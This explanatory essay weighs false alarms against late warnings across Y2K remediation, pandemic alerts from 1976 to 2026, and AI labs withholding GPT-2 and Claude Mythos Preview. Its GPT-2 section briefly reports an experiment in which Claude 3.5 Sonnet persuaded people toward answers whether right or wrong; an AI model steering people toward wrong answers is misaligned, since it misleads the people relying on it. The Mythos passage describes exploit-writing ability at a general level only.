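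National comparisons are therefore badly confounded. Russia is the weakest case for the sceptics, because its power stations could switch to manual operation and it received American and European help. Italy shows that a late and selective effort could succeed once others had done much of the work. South Korea is stronger evidence for the sceptics, but it did have failures, including lost heating in apartment buildings and faulty patient registration at two hospitals. Government inactivity is also a poor measure of how much a country's companies had repaired.

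Comparing small firms with large ones in the same country is more informative, since they shared a power grid, banks and a phone network. Many small American firms and schools did little, and few reported trouble. This is good evidence that small organisations could safely wait, but not that banks could, because a small firm could write its invoices by hand for a week and usually ran standard software that its supplier would patch.

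Anderson's survey of Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, provides more direct evidence. Staff listed their systems, looked for faults and considered what would have happened if they had ignored each one. None of the faults would have had a serious effect. If an electronic door system failed, for instance, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. But suppliers had already provided patches for the university's most expensive vulnerable equipment, so the survey shows that customers could safely do little, but not that suppliers could.

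The best comparison is between repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system. One US state deliberately left three computers unrepaired, and they shut down when the date changed. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice. These cases prove that some repairs mattered, but they are too few to show how much damage there would have been without any repairs. Companies could have supplied far better evidence by publishing what their unrepaired programs did in tests, but Anderson complained that many had spent a fortune and refused to share their findings.

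### Three claims that need separate answers

People who argue about Y2K often conflate three claims: that the fault was real, that a catastrophe was likely, and that the spending was efficient.

Tests and actual failures leave no doubt that the Y2K bug could stop programs or corrupt their results. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* also reports that one consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64% could produce wrong results. However, the consultancy had a commercial interest in finding faults, and its count included minor ones, such as refusing to accept a date after 1999.

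The evidence that a catastrophe was likely is much weaker. People feared for power stations, lifts and factories largely because of their embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested 0.001%, a rate 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain that difference, because the estimate describes the chips themselves. The case for an averted disaster is stronger for large financial and administrative systems, which used dates constantly and could take years to change. If every bank and benefit office had ignored the bug, severe economic disruption would have been quite plausible, though far short of the end of civilisation.

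Experts disagree about how much of the spending was worthwhile. The information systems researcher Leon Kappelman, who had worked on several Y2K committees, guessed that 80–90% of it was well spent, according to Slate. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, compared the spending to fire insurance but conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much (*Y2K aftermath*, Guenier, 2000).

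The insurance argument can justify a programme as a whole without justifying every part of it. Suppose a country spends USD 100 billion to remove a 5% risk of disaster. By the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than USD 2 trillion. But if the first 40 billion, spent on critical systems, would cut the risk to 0.5%, that part is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than about USD 0.9 trillion. The other 60 billion removes only the last 0.5%, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than USD 12 trillion, which is more than the US economy then produced in a year.

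### Fixing things when they broke

The cheaper alternative was to "fix on failure", which meant repairing a system only if it went wrong, without paying to search for faults first. If the repair costs the same either way, the cost-loss rule shows when a device is worth checking in advance, with the share of faulty devices as the probability. If a check costs USD 100 and 2% of chips are faulty, it is worthwhile for any device whose failure would do more than USD 5,000 of damage. If only 0.001% are faulty, the damage has to exceed USD 10 million. Once the lower failure rate was known, it made little sense to check office equipment. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government organisation at the time, recalls official advice to check even the microwave ovens.

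Waiting for systems to fail before fixing them would have been reckless where the first failure could kill people. Umpleby describes reactor monitoring systems in Russia and Ukraine that could not handle the change of date to 2000. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down and then find enough electricity to cool the cores for months, in winter.

Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems, such as aircraft navigation, needed advance repair because they must respond continuously. This exception is too narrow. A bank that processes its accounts overnight can still collapse if the program takes months to repair. Waiting is also dangerous when errors are hard to notice or a backlog does harm. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's later essay, *Y2K*, recalled finding faults in systems for medical laboratories, where samples spoil and some tests are urgent.

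Quiggin argues that evidence available in early 1999 should have been enough to justify the cheaper approach, because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, so if no critical system failed that year, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But zero failures in 1999 would not have been very surprising even if the expected number was three, and an expected three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000. Brown and Campbell also noted that errors before the New Year tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which were often less critical.

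A change of policy would also have come too late to save most of the money. About USD 29 billion of the Commerce Department's USD 114 billion total was spent in 1999. Even if everyone had stopped work that January, the US would have saved only about a quarter of the total, plus whatever it spent in 2000 and 2001.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed, so the original warning can look foolish. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that after the date had passed, national coordinators mainly had to deal with "second guessing" by people who had not been involved. Another commenter on Quiggin's essay, an embedded systems programmer, said that when nothing happened, the media would accuse officials of wasting money if they had prepared and of being stupid but lucky if they had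 not. Some opponents of climate policy and vaccination now cite Y2K as proof that experts raise false alarms.

Officials could have cited the quiet New Year as proof of success even if they had wasted every dollar. To show that the money was well spent, they needed records of what the repairs had prevented. Even in January 2000, they could have taken a sample of old programs from backup copies, run them with the new date and worked out what each failure would have cost. But Australia's official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits, and Quiggin found the longer American report little better.

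## What have false alarms and misses cost in pandemic warning?

False alarms about pandemics have cost billions of dollars, led to some serious vaccine injuries and embarrassed the agencies that raised them. The epidemics that officials warned about too late did far more damage, although nobody knows how much of it an earlier warning would have prevented. Many commentators believe that criticism of one false alarm made officials slower to raise the next, but there is little evidence for this.

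### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unusual influenza virus in samples from recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit had died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 people in the US, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by David Sencer, the CDC's director in 1976, and his colleague Donald Millar, reports that blood tests showed the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. But investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

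On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Vaccine makers had just finished the next winter's flu vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to grow it. After that, they could not resume production for several months. One committee member wanted to make a vaccine against the virus and stockpile it. Sencer instead recommended vaccinating the whole population, arguing in a memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided USD 135 million.

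When vaccination began on 1 October, nobody had found the virus outside Fort Dix. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating between 40 and 45 million people, and mass vaccination never resumed.

The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 cases among 45 million. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* at the request of the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, estimated one death per two million vaccinated, or a little over 20 in all. Sencer and Millar maintain that it is still unclear whether the vaccine caused the cases.

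Unlike with Y2K, it is hard to argue that the response in this case averted a disaster, because the virus had apparently stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine.

### A decision with no way back

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg describe how Stallones, one of the experts, explained the committee's reasoning. He drew a four-cell table like the one for the cost-loss rule. In this table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. A false alarm did no such harm, so by this reasoning any chance of a pandemic, however small, justified vaccinating everyone.

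Counting the side effects doesn't raise the threshold by much. Suppose that vaccinating everyone at once would kill 20 people but save 100,000 in a severe pandemic. It would then save lives on average if the chance of such a pandemic were above 1 in 5,000. But the government could have made the vaccine and kept it in stock until the virus reappeared. If that would still have saved 90,000 people, vaccinating at once would save only 10,000 more, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 500.

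The value of acting early therefore depended on how fast the states could vaccinate. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. Sencer and Millar reply that health officials feared the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. The programme's pace partly supports this fear. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken nearly a year, though demand would surely have been higher during a visible epidemic.

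Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to decide within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, but could have decided much later whether to inject it. They also criticise the failure to state what evidence would change the plan. Officials reviewed the programme in June, July and December, but the only condition Ford had publicly named was the possibility of a pandemic, whose probability his advisers called "unknown". As long as they told him a pandemic was still possible, he had no grounds for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

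Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 several months separated a spring outbreak at an army base from the widespread outbreaks of late summer. A quiet summer in 1976 was therefore not very reassuring, but a quiet October was more so, because the 1918 pandemic was near its worst by October. A review in autumn 1976 could have taken this into account before millions of people had received the vaccine.

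The false alarm also interfered with protection against A/Victoria, an ordinary flu strain, because manufacturers had combined its vaccine with the swine flu vaccine. When A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the suspension was still in force, and Califano had to decide whether to release a vaccine that might cause Guillain-Barré. He released it for people at high risk, and he dismissed Sencer.

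The damage to trust is harder to measure. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected critics to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They thought the effect on the general public was small and might even have been positive, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information on the subject. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a much later modelling study, describes a sustained effect on people's willingness to seek vaccines.

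### Five million deaths or 150 million

The next prominent alarm concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that was killing poultry across Asia and occasionally infecting people. On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations' newly appointed influenza coordinator, told reporters that a pandemic could kill "anything from 5 to 150 million" people. According to *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005), he said preparations over the next few months would make the difference between the two figures. He also said he was almost certain a pandemic would come soon, then softened this to "very likely".

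Many news reports emphasised the higher number. RFE/RL (2005) reported that a pandemic could kill up to 150 million people. ABC News' *U.N. Flu Czar Warns of Coming Flu Pandemic* included his condition, "if the world does not take action", and CIDRAP News' *UN names global coordinator flu threats* (2005) gave the full range. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO), where Nabarro had worked until then, said that 2 to 7.4 million deaths was a reasonable working forecast, according to Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths*. In November another WHO official, David Heymann, said that no estimate was possible because the virus could become more or less dangerous as it mutated, according to UN News' *UN officials detail priorities for combating potentially deadly bird flu pandemic* (2005).

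Heymann's remark shows a weakness in Nabarro's range. Nabarro attributed the thirtyfold difference between its low and high ends mainly to how well governments prepared, but much of it depended on how lethal the virus would be, which governments could not control. If a pandemic had killed five million people, he could have credited the preparations even if the real reason was that the virus was mild.

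A year later Nabarro denied that the warnings had been "overblown". He said at a press conference summarised by the United Nations that people tend to call a warning exaggerated when the bad event does not happen soon. The 2009 pandemic came from a different virus and killed far fewer than five million people. H5N1 has still not caused a pandemic. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) reports that countries recorded 1,005 human cases between 2003 and early October 2026.

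In response to the alarm of 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for USD 7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu. Much of this was for vaccine factories, antiviral drugs and planning, which would also be useful against other strains, and the US drew on its stock of antivirals in 2009. This makes the spending much easier to defend than vaccinating everyone against a single strain.

### The pandemic of 2009

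In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) appeared in Mexico and the US. At the time, the WHO used a six-phase scale. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people and causing outbreaks in communities. Phase 5 meant that this was happening in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant that the virus had also caused community outbreaks in another region. The scale measured spread but not severity, so a virus no deadlier than ordinary flu could reach phase 6.

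The WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, when countries had reported 144 deaths. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate. But several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, and most people took the word "pandemic" to mean something like 1918. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated only about six million people.

Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, accused the WHO of quietly dropping the requirement that a pandemic be severe. In a newspaper article quoted by Inside Story, they wrote that a virus had then appeared that "fit the new pandemic definition – but not the old one". The WHO did remove a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website in May 2009. It replied that the phrase was only a description and that severity had never been a formal criterion for its pandemic phases.

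In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also complained that the WHO had kept its advisers' names and commercial interests secret. Some critics said drug companies had engineered the alarm.

The WHO had already asked a committee of outside experts to review its conduct, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the book on the 1976 programme. In WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. It argued that critics should judge officials by what was known at the time, and early reports from Mexico had suggested a more dangerous virus. But it agreed that the WHO should have measured severity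 consistently, used simpler pandemic phases and disclosed its advisers' names. Chan said that a draft had cleared the WHO of inventing a "fake pandemic" to benefit industry, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011). The Associated Press headlined its report on the same draft "WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed" (Avian Flu Diary's *IHR Review Committee Report On The Pandemic Of 2009* (2011)).

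When the critics made their case, the only firm count was about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. In 2012, researchers led by Fatimah Dawood of the CDC estimated that the 2009 H1N1 virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). That is similar to the toll of an ordinary flu season, but about 80% of those who died were under 65, so the pandemic took many more years of life.

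The warning of a pandemic was therefore a hit, while any warning of a catastrophe like 1918 was a false alarm. Much of the dispute arose because many governments and journalists took the WHO's warning of a pandemic as a warning of such a catastrophe. In 2013 the WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised governments to base their response on their own risk assessments.

### Did criticism make officials slower?

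An Ebola epidemic in West Africa came to light in March 2014. The virus kills about half the people it infects. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. By 2016 the epidemic had killed about 11,300 people.

Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior WHO officials hesitated to declare the 2014 Ebola outbreak an emergency because they worried that doing so would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO had also cut its budget for responding to outbreaks by about half. Fear of seeming alarmist again, after criticism of its response to the 2009 flu pandemic, may have contributed to the delay, but the other reasons are enough to explain it.

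The WHO's other decisions are also evidence against a lasting reluctance to raise the alarm. It declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, three months before it declared one over Ebola. In February 2016 it declared another over birth defects linked to the Zika virus, while scientists were still unsure that the virus caused them.

The delay in January 2020 was much shorter. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January to discuss the new coronavirus in Wuhan, China, that causes COVID-19. China had reported more than 500 cases and 17 deaths. Members disagreed about whether this was an international emergency. Several thought it was too early to call it one because so few cases had appeared abroad. They also disliked having to choose between an emergency and no emergency, and suggested adding an intermediate level. By the time the committee met again on 30 January, there were more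 than 7,700 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. The committee recommended declaring an emergency, and the WHO did so that day.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response in 2021. It concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. The panel was at least as critical of governments, too many of which waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month, and the WHO's delay doesn't explain the weeks that governments wasted after the declaration.

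France is better evidence that a false alarm can weaken later preparations. After 2009, politicians and journalists mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much vaccine. The state then let its emergency stock of masks shrink from well over a billion to about 117 million surgical masks by early 2020. Many people in France blame the mockery, but the government had also made employers responsible for some of the stock in 2013, and old masks had passed their expiry dates. Even in France, the false alarm mainly affected spending between emergencies, not how quickly officials raised the alarm.

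The WHO gained the power to declare an international emergency in June 2007 and first used it in April 2009. It has no earlier record of declarations, so we can't compare how quickly it acted before and after critics accused it of exaggerating.

### A new highest level of alert

After COVID-19, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that lets the WHO declare international health emergencies. The amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025), add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency. To declare one, the WHO must find that a disease has spread widely across countries or is at high risk of doing so, and that it is overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is likely to. The new level therefore accounts for severity, unlike the 2009 phases. The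 amendment process began with a US proposal, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), but the US government rejected the amendments in 2025.

The emergency committee of January 2020 had asked for a warning level below an emergency, not above it. Adding a higher level could still help, because officials may find it easier to declare an ordinary emergency when a stronger warning is still available. But governments might also learn to ignore anything below the top level.

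The WHO first had to choose between the two levels of emergency in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and spread to Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine. On 17 May the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists ten confirmed cases in the two countries and 246 suspected ones, compared with about 1,700 reported cases when the WHO declared the 2014 Ebola emergency. Tedros said at a briefing published by the WHO (2026) that no director-general had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him on both points.

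The early warning did not prevent a disaster. By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and fighting has made it hard for health workers to reach patients. The epidemic might have been worse if Tedros had waited, but its toll still weakens the argument that a faster declaration in 2014 would by itself have saved most of those who died.

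### Bird flu again

In March 2024, American officials found H5N1 in dairy cattle, and farm workers soon caught it. In June, Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, said a bird flu pandemic was a question of when, not if. Nabarro had said much the same in 2005, and neither gave a date by which to judge the forecast.

About 70 Americans had caught H5N1 bird flu by early 2025, most with mild symptoms. Five more cases followed in Washington State and Oregon in October and November 2026, including that of a dairy worker who died on 1 November (Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026)). This was the first reported death linked to infected cattle. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), which covers the three Washington cases, reports no evidence of spread between people and rates the risk to the general population as low.

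No pandemic has followed the warnings so far, but it is too early to call them false alarms. Each new infection gives the virus another chance to adapt to humans, so more than two years without a pandemic is only modestly reassuring. The WHO's warning is milder than Redfield's. An agency can be right to call the current risk low and still ask countries to report every case.

### Comparing the costs

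The table compares the main episodes, using figures that cover different places and periods.

| Episode | Problem with the warning | Money | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | False alarm | USD 135 million approved by Congress | About 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré, about 20 deaths |
| Bird flu, 2005 | Unfulfilled | USD 7.1 billion requested in the US | None known from the response |
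| H1N1, 2009 | Many people expected a severe pandemic | GBP 1.2 billion spent in Britain | Over 1,300 reported cases of narcolepsy after vaccination |
| Ebola, 2014 | Late | USD 2.2 billion of output lost in three countries in 2015 | About 11,300 deaths |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Slightly late, then widely ignored | USD 22 trillion of output lost, 2020–25 (forecast) | About 15 million deaths by the end of 2021 |

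The first three rows show the costs of responding, and the last two show the costs of the epidemics themselves. Sencer and Millar put the 1976 programme at less than USD 500 million in 2006 prices. The independent panel's forecast of the loss from COVID-19 is about 44,000 times that amount. This explains why Sencer and Millar think it better to overreact than to underreact, although they ran the programme and so have an obvious interest in saying so.

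But earlier warnings might have prevented only a small part of the losses from these epidemics. If declaring an emergency eight days earlier had reduced the damage from COVID-19 by 0.1%, it would have saved USD 22 billion, the cost of 44 programmes like the one in 1976, but it would have saved nothing if governments had ignored it as they ignored the later declaration. The 11,300 deaths from Ebola are an upper limit on the deaths caused by the delay in 2014, and the true number could be far smaller.

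Late warnings can also damage trust. The US gave the WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a reason for leaving the organisation, although President Trump had other complaints too, including the size of American contributions. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and deprived the WHO of its largest donor, a greater loss than any false alarm has caused it.

The WHO did warn about Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19, so neither was a miss in the strict sense. These five episodes are also not a fair sample of pandemic warnings, because people remember them for ending in disaster or embarrassment, and few remember an outbreak that officials investigated and correctly dismissed. Without a count of those correct dismissals, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate or tell whether health officials set their threshold for warning too high or too low.

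## Was it a false alarm to hold back GPT-2?

OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, a program that writes text. The misuses OpenAI feared mostly came years later, with much better systems. Holding the program back was still defensible, because a few months' delay did little harm and OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas nobody can recall a program once others have copied it. AI companies have since withheld other systems and findings, and some critics cite GPT-2 as a reason not to believe those companies.

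### What OpenAI said

OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit research lab, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the full version, the training code and the data.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four feared misuses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It gives no probability, estimate of harm or date for any of them. It calls the decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and says, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also concedes that other researchers could reproduce the model. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and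 Miles Brundage said the lab was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad.

OpenAI's announcement did not use the words "too dangerous". Journalists introduced the phrase almost immediately, and by November they were attributing it to OpenAI, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019) and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI had said it was not confident enough that the model was safe, but many readers took this as a confident claim that the model was dangerous, which is much stronger and much easier to ridicule when nothing happens.

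### Nine months in four stages

At first OpenAI had no timetable for releasing the full model. In May 2019 it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and watching for harm after each one. It measured size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

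| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model scored only 0.19 higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing it. Once the smaller version was public, holding back the full model did little to protect readers from convincing fakes. But the survey did not show that the text was harmless. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. People had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In August OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

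OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. It had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. One reason for such a high bar is that machine-written text is rare. Suppose a program wrote 1 in every 100 posts on a website, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the posts people wrote. Among 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. If both error rates were 0.1%, it would catch nearly all of the 100 machine-written posts and wrongly flag about ten others.

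By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only modestly reassuring, because the text was hard to detect and spammers do not announce their methods. Some misuse could easily have escaped notice, as OpenAI acknowledged. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had early access, showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing and getting it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

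### How much time the delay bought

OpenAI hoped to use the delay to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let the public get used to programs of this kind, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models. But by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of the computing at about USD 50,000 and reports results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. Anyone could then download a rough equivalent of the model that OpenAI was still holding back, so the nine-month delay was effective for only about six months.

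Under the cost-loss rule, a short delay is justified only at a higher probability of harm, because it prevents only part of the loss. Suppose a harmful text generator would do USD 100 million of damage, spread evenly over the next five years, and delaying its release would cost researchers USD 1 million. If the delay could prevent all the damage, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. If someone else releases an equivalent after six months, the delay prevents only a tenth of the damage, and the threshold rises to 10%. The figures are invented, and OpenAI published no probability to compare with these thresholds.

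The delay influenced some other groups. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the largest GPT-2, and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of its own model, GROVER. The Brown students disagreed. They argued that secrecy made sense only if the model was hard to copy, that it was easy to copy, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by other such models.

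### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Some researchers complained that OpenAI was after media attention. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) summed up this complaint the day after the announcement. OpenAI had no text generator to sell at the time, but it was recruiting, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. This doesn't show that OpenAI's worry was insincere, since a lab can believe its own warning and still enjoy the attention.

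A better criticism was that OpenAI had shown too little evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in a commentary that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without a detailed analysis while refusing access to academics. The researcher Delip Rao told The Verge that the words "too dangerous" had been "casually thrown out". Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), pointed out that nobody can verify results from a model they cannot examine. He also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. In the most famous sample, a news story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

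Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as the image editor Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows what they can do. Most people now know that a photograph may be doctored, so Photoshop has done much less damage than people feared.

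Eric Zelikman, in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), replied that the main danger was volume. A program could fake public support for a policy by writing thousands of short, varied comments in favour of it. Zhang's remedy is weak against this because a sceptical reader can doubt any single comment but cannot tell how many of the people in a discussion are real. A reader who doubts all of them has to give up on the discussion too.

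Zelikman accepted that someone would probably reproduce the model within months, and that the governments and companies with most to gain from misusing it could build their own. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, thought this made the policy counterproductive, since it shut out students and academics with few resources but did little to stop malicious groups. Zelikman's main defence was that AI researchers should practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm, so that they would have rules ready for harder ones. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, also called the staged release "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review.

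It is doubtful whether the rehearsal helped. For several years, most companies preferred to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. When Stability AI tried something like a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). And if the public mistakes a rehearsal for a real warning, it may take the next warning less seriously.

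### Clark's verdict five years later

Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he says that every use OpenAI listed, good and bad, did come about, but mostly with much better systems released much later. By 2024, the malicious uses had also mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online.

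Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by assuming that wrongdoers would be as skilled and well funded as it was. In practice, misuse grew when companies gave the technology simple interfaces, such as ChatGPT's, that people without technical skill could use.

Later machine-written spam and disinformation therefore support OpenAI's general forecast, but not its fear about GPT-2. OpenAI had written about "systems like GPT-2" without setting a date, and spammers were very likely to use a cheap way of writing text at some point. Better evidence of what newer models can do doesn't support the original warning either. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at persuading others to choose an answer, whether it was right or wrong. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a far more capable model than GPT-2, and the experiment measured persuasion under test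 conditions, not the amount of disinformation in circulation.

GPT-2 is easier to judge than Y2K because the precaution ended. After November 2019 anyone could use the full model, and the serious harm that had been feared did not follow. The nine months of preparation seem unlikely to have averted it, because the main defence they produced was a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone.

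Clark also regrets how OpenAI made its case. It had compared readers' reactions to real and machine-written news, but had done no experiments to support some of its other claims, such as the one about impersonation. He suspects that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown project fits this explanation, but other groups had their own reasons to build such models. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019.

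Nobody could have kept the technology scarce for long. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most USD 100,000 in 2019 and about USD 500 in 2024, and concludes that a technology that gets cheaper that fast is impossible to control. But a temporary delay can still be useful if people use the time to remove the danger. They could do little about GPT-2, because the weakness was readers' trust in what they read. Software flaws are different because programmers can repair them.

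### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded, said it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

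Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company reported thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one and some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The figures are Anthropic's own, but the software's maintainers could confirm individual flaws.

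Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had already noticed a change. He said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until recently, and that then "the world switched". His remark supports the general claim that AI had become good at this work, but not the specific claims about Mythos. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but added, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

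The security company AISLE found that small, free models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, notes that AISLE had shown these models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs by itself. Much of the difficulty is finding the right piece of code among millions of lines. If small models can do more of the work than Anthropic implied, the danger is greater but restricting Mythos is less useful, because attackers can use the small models too.

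The delay also hurt defenders. Supporters of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and usually reuse, told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender had Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was struck by how much everyone depended on the judgement of a few private companies that do not answer to the public.

### "Scare, hype, release"

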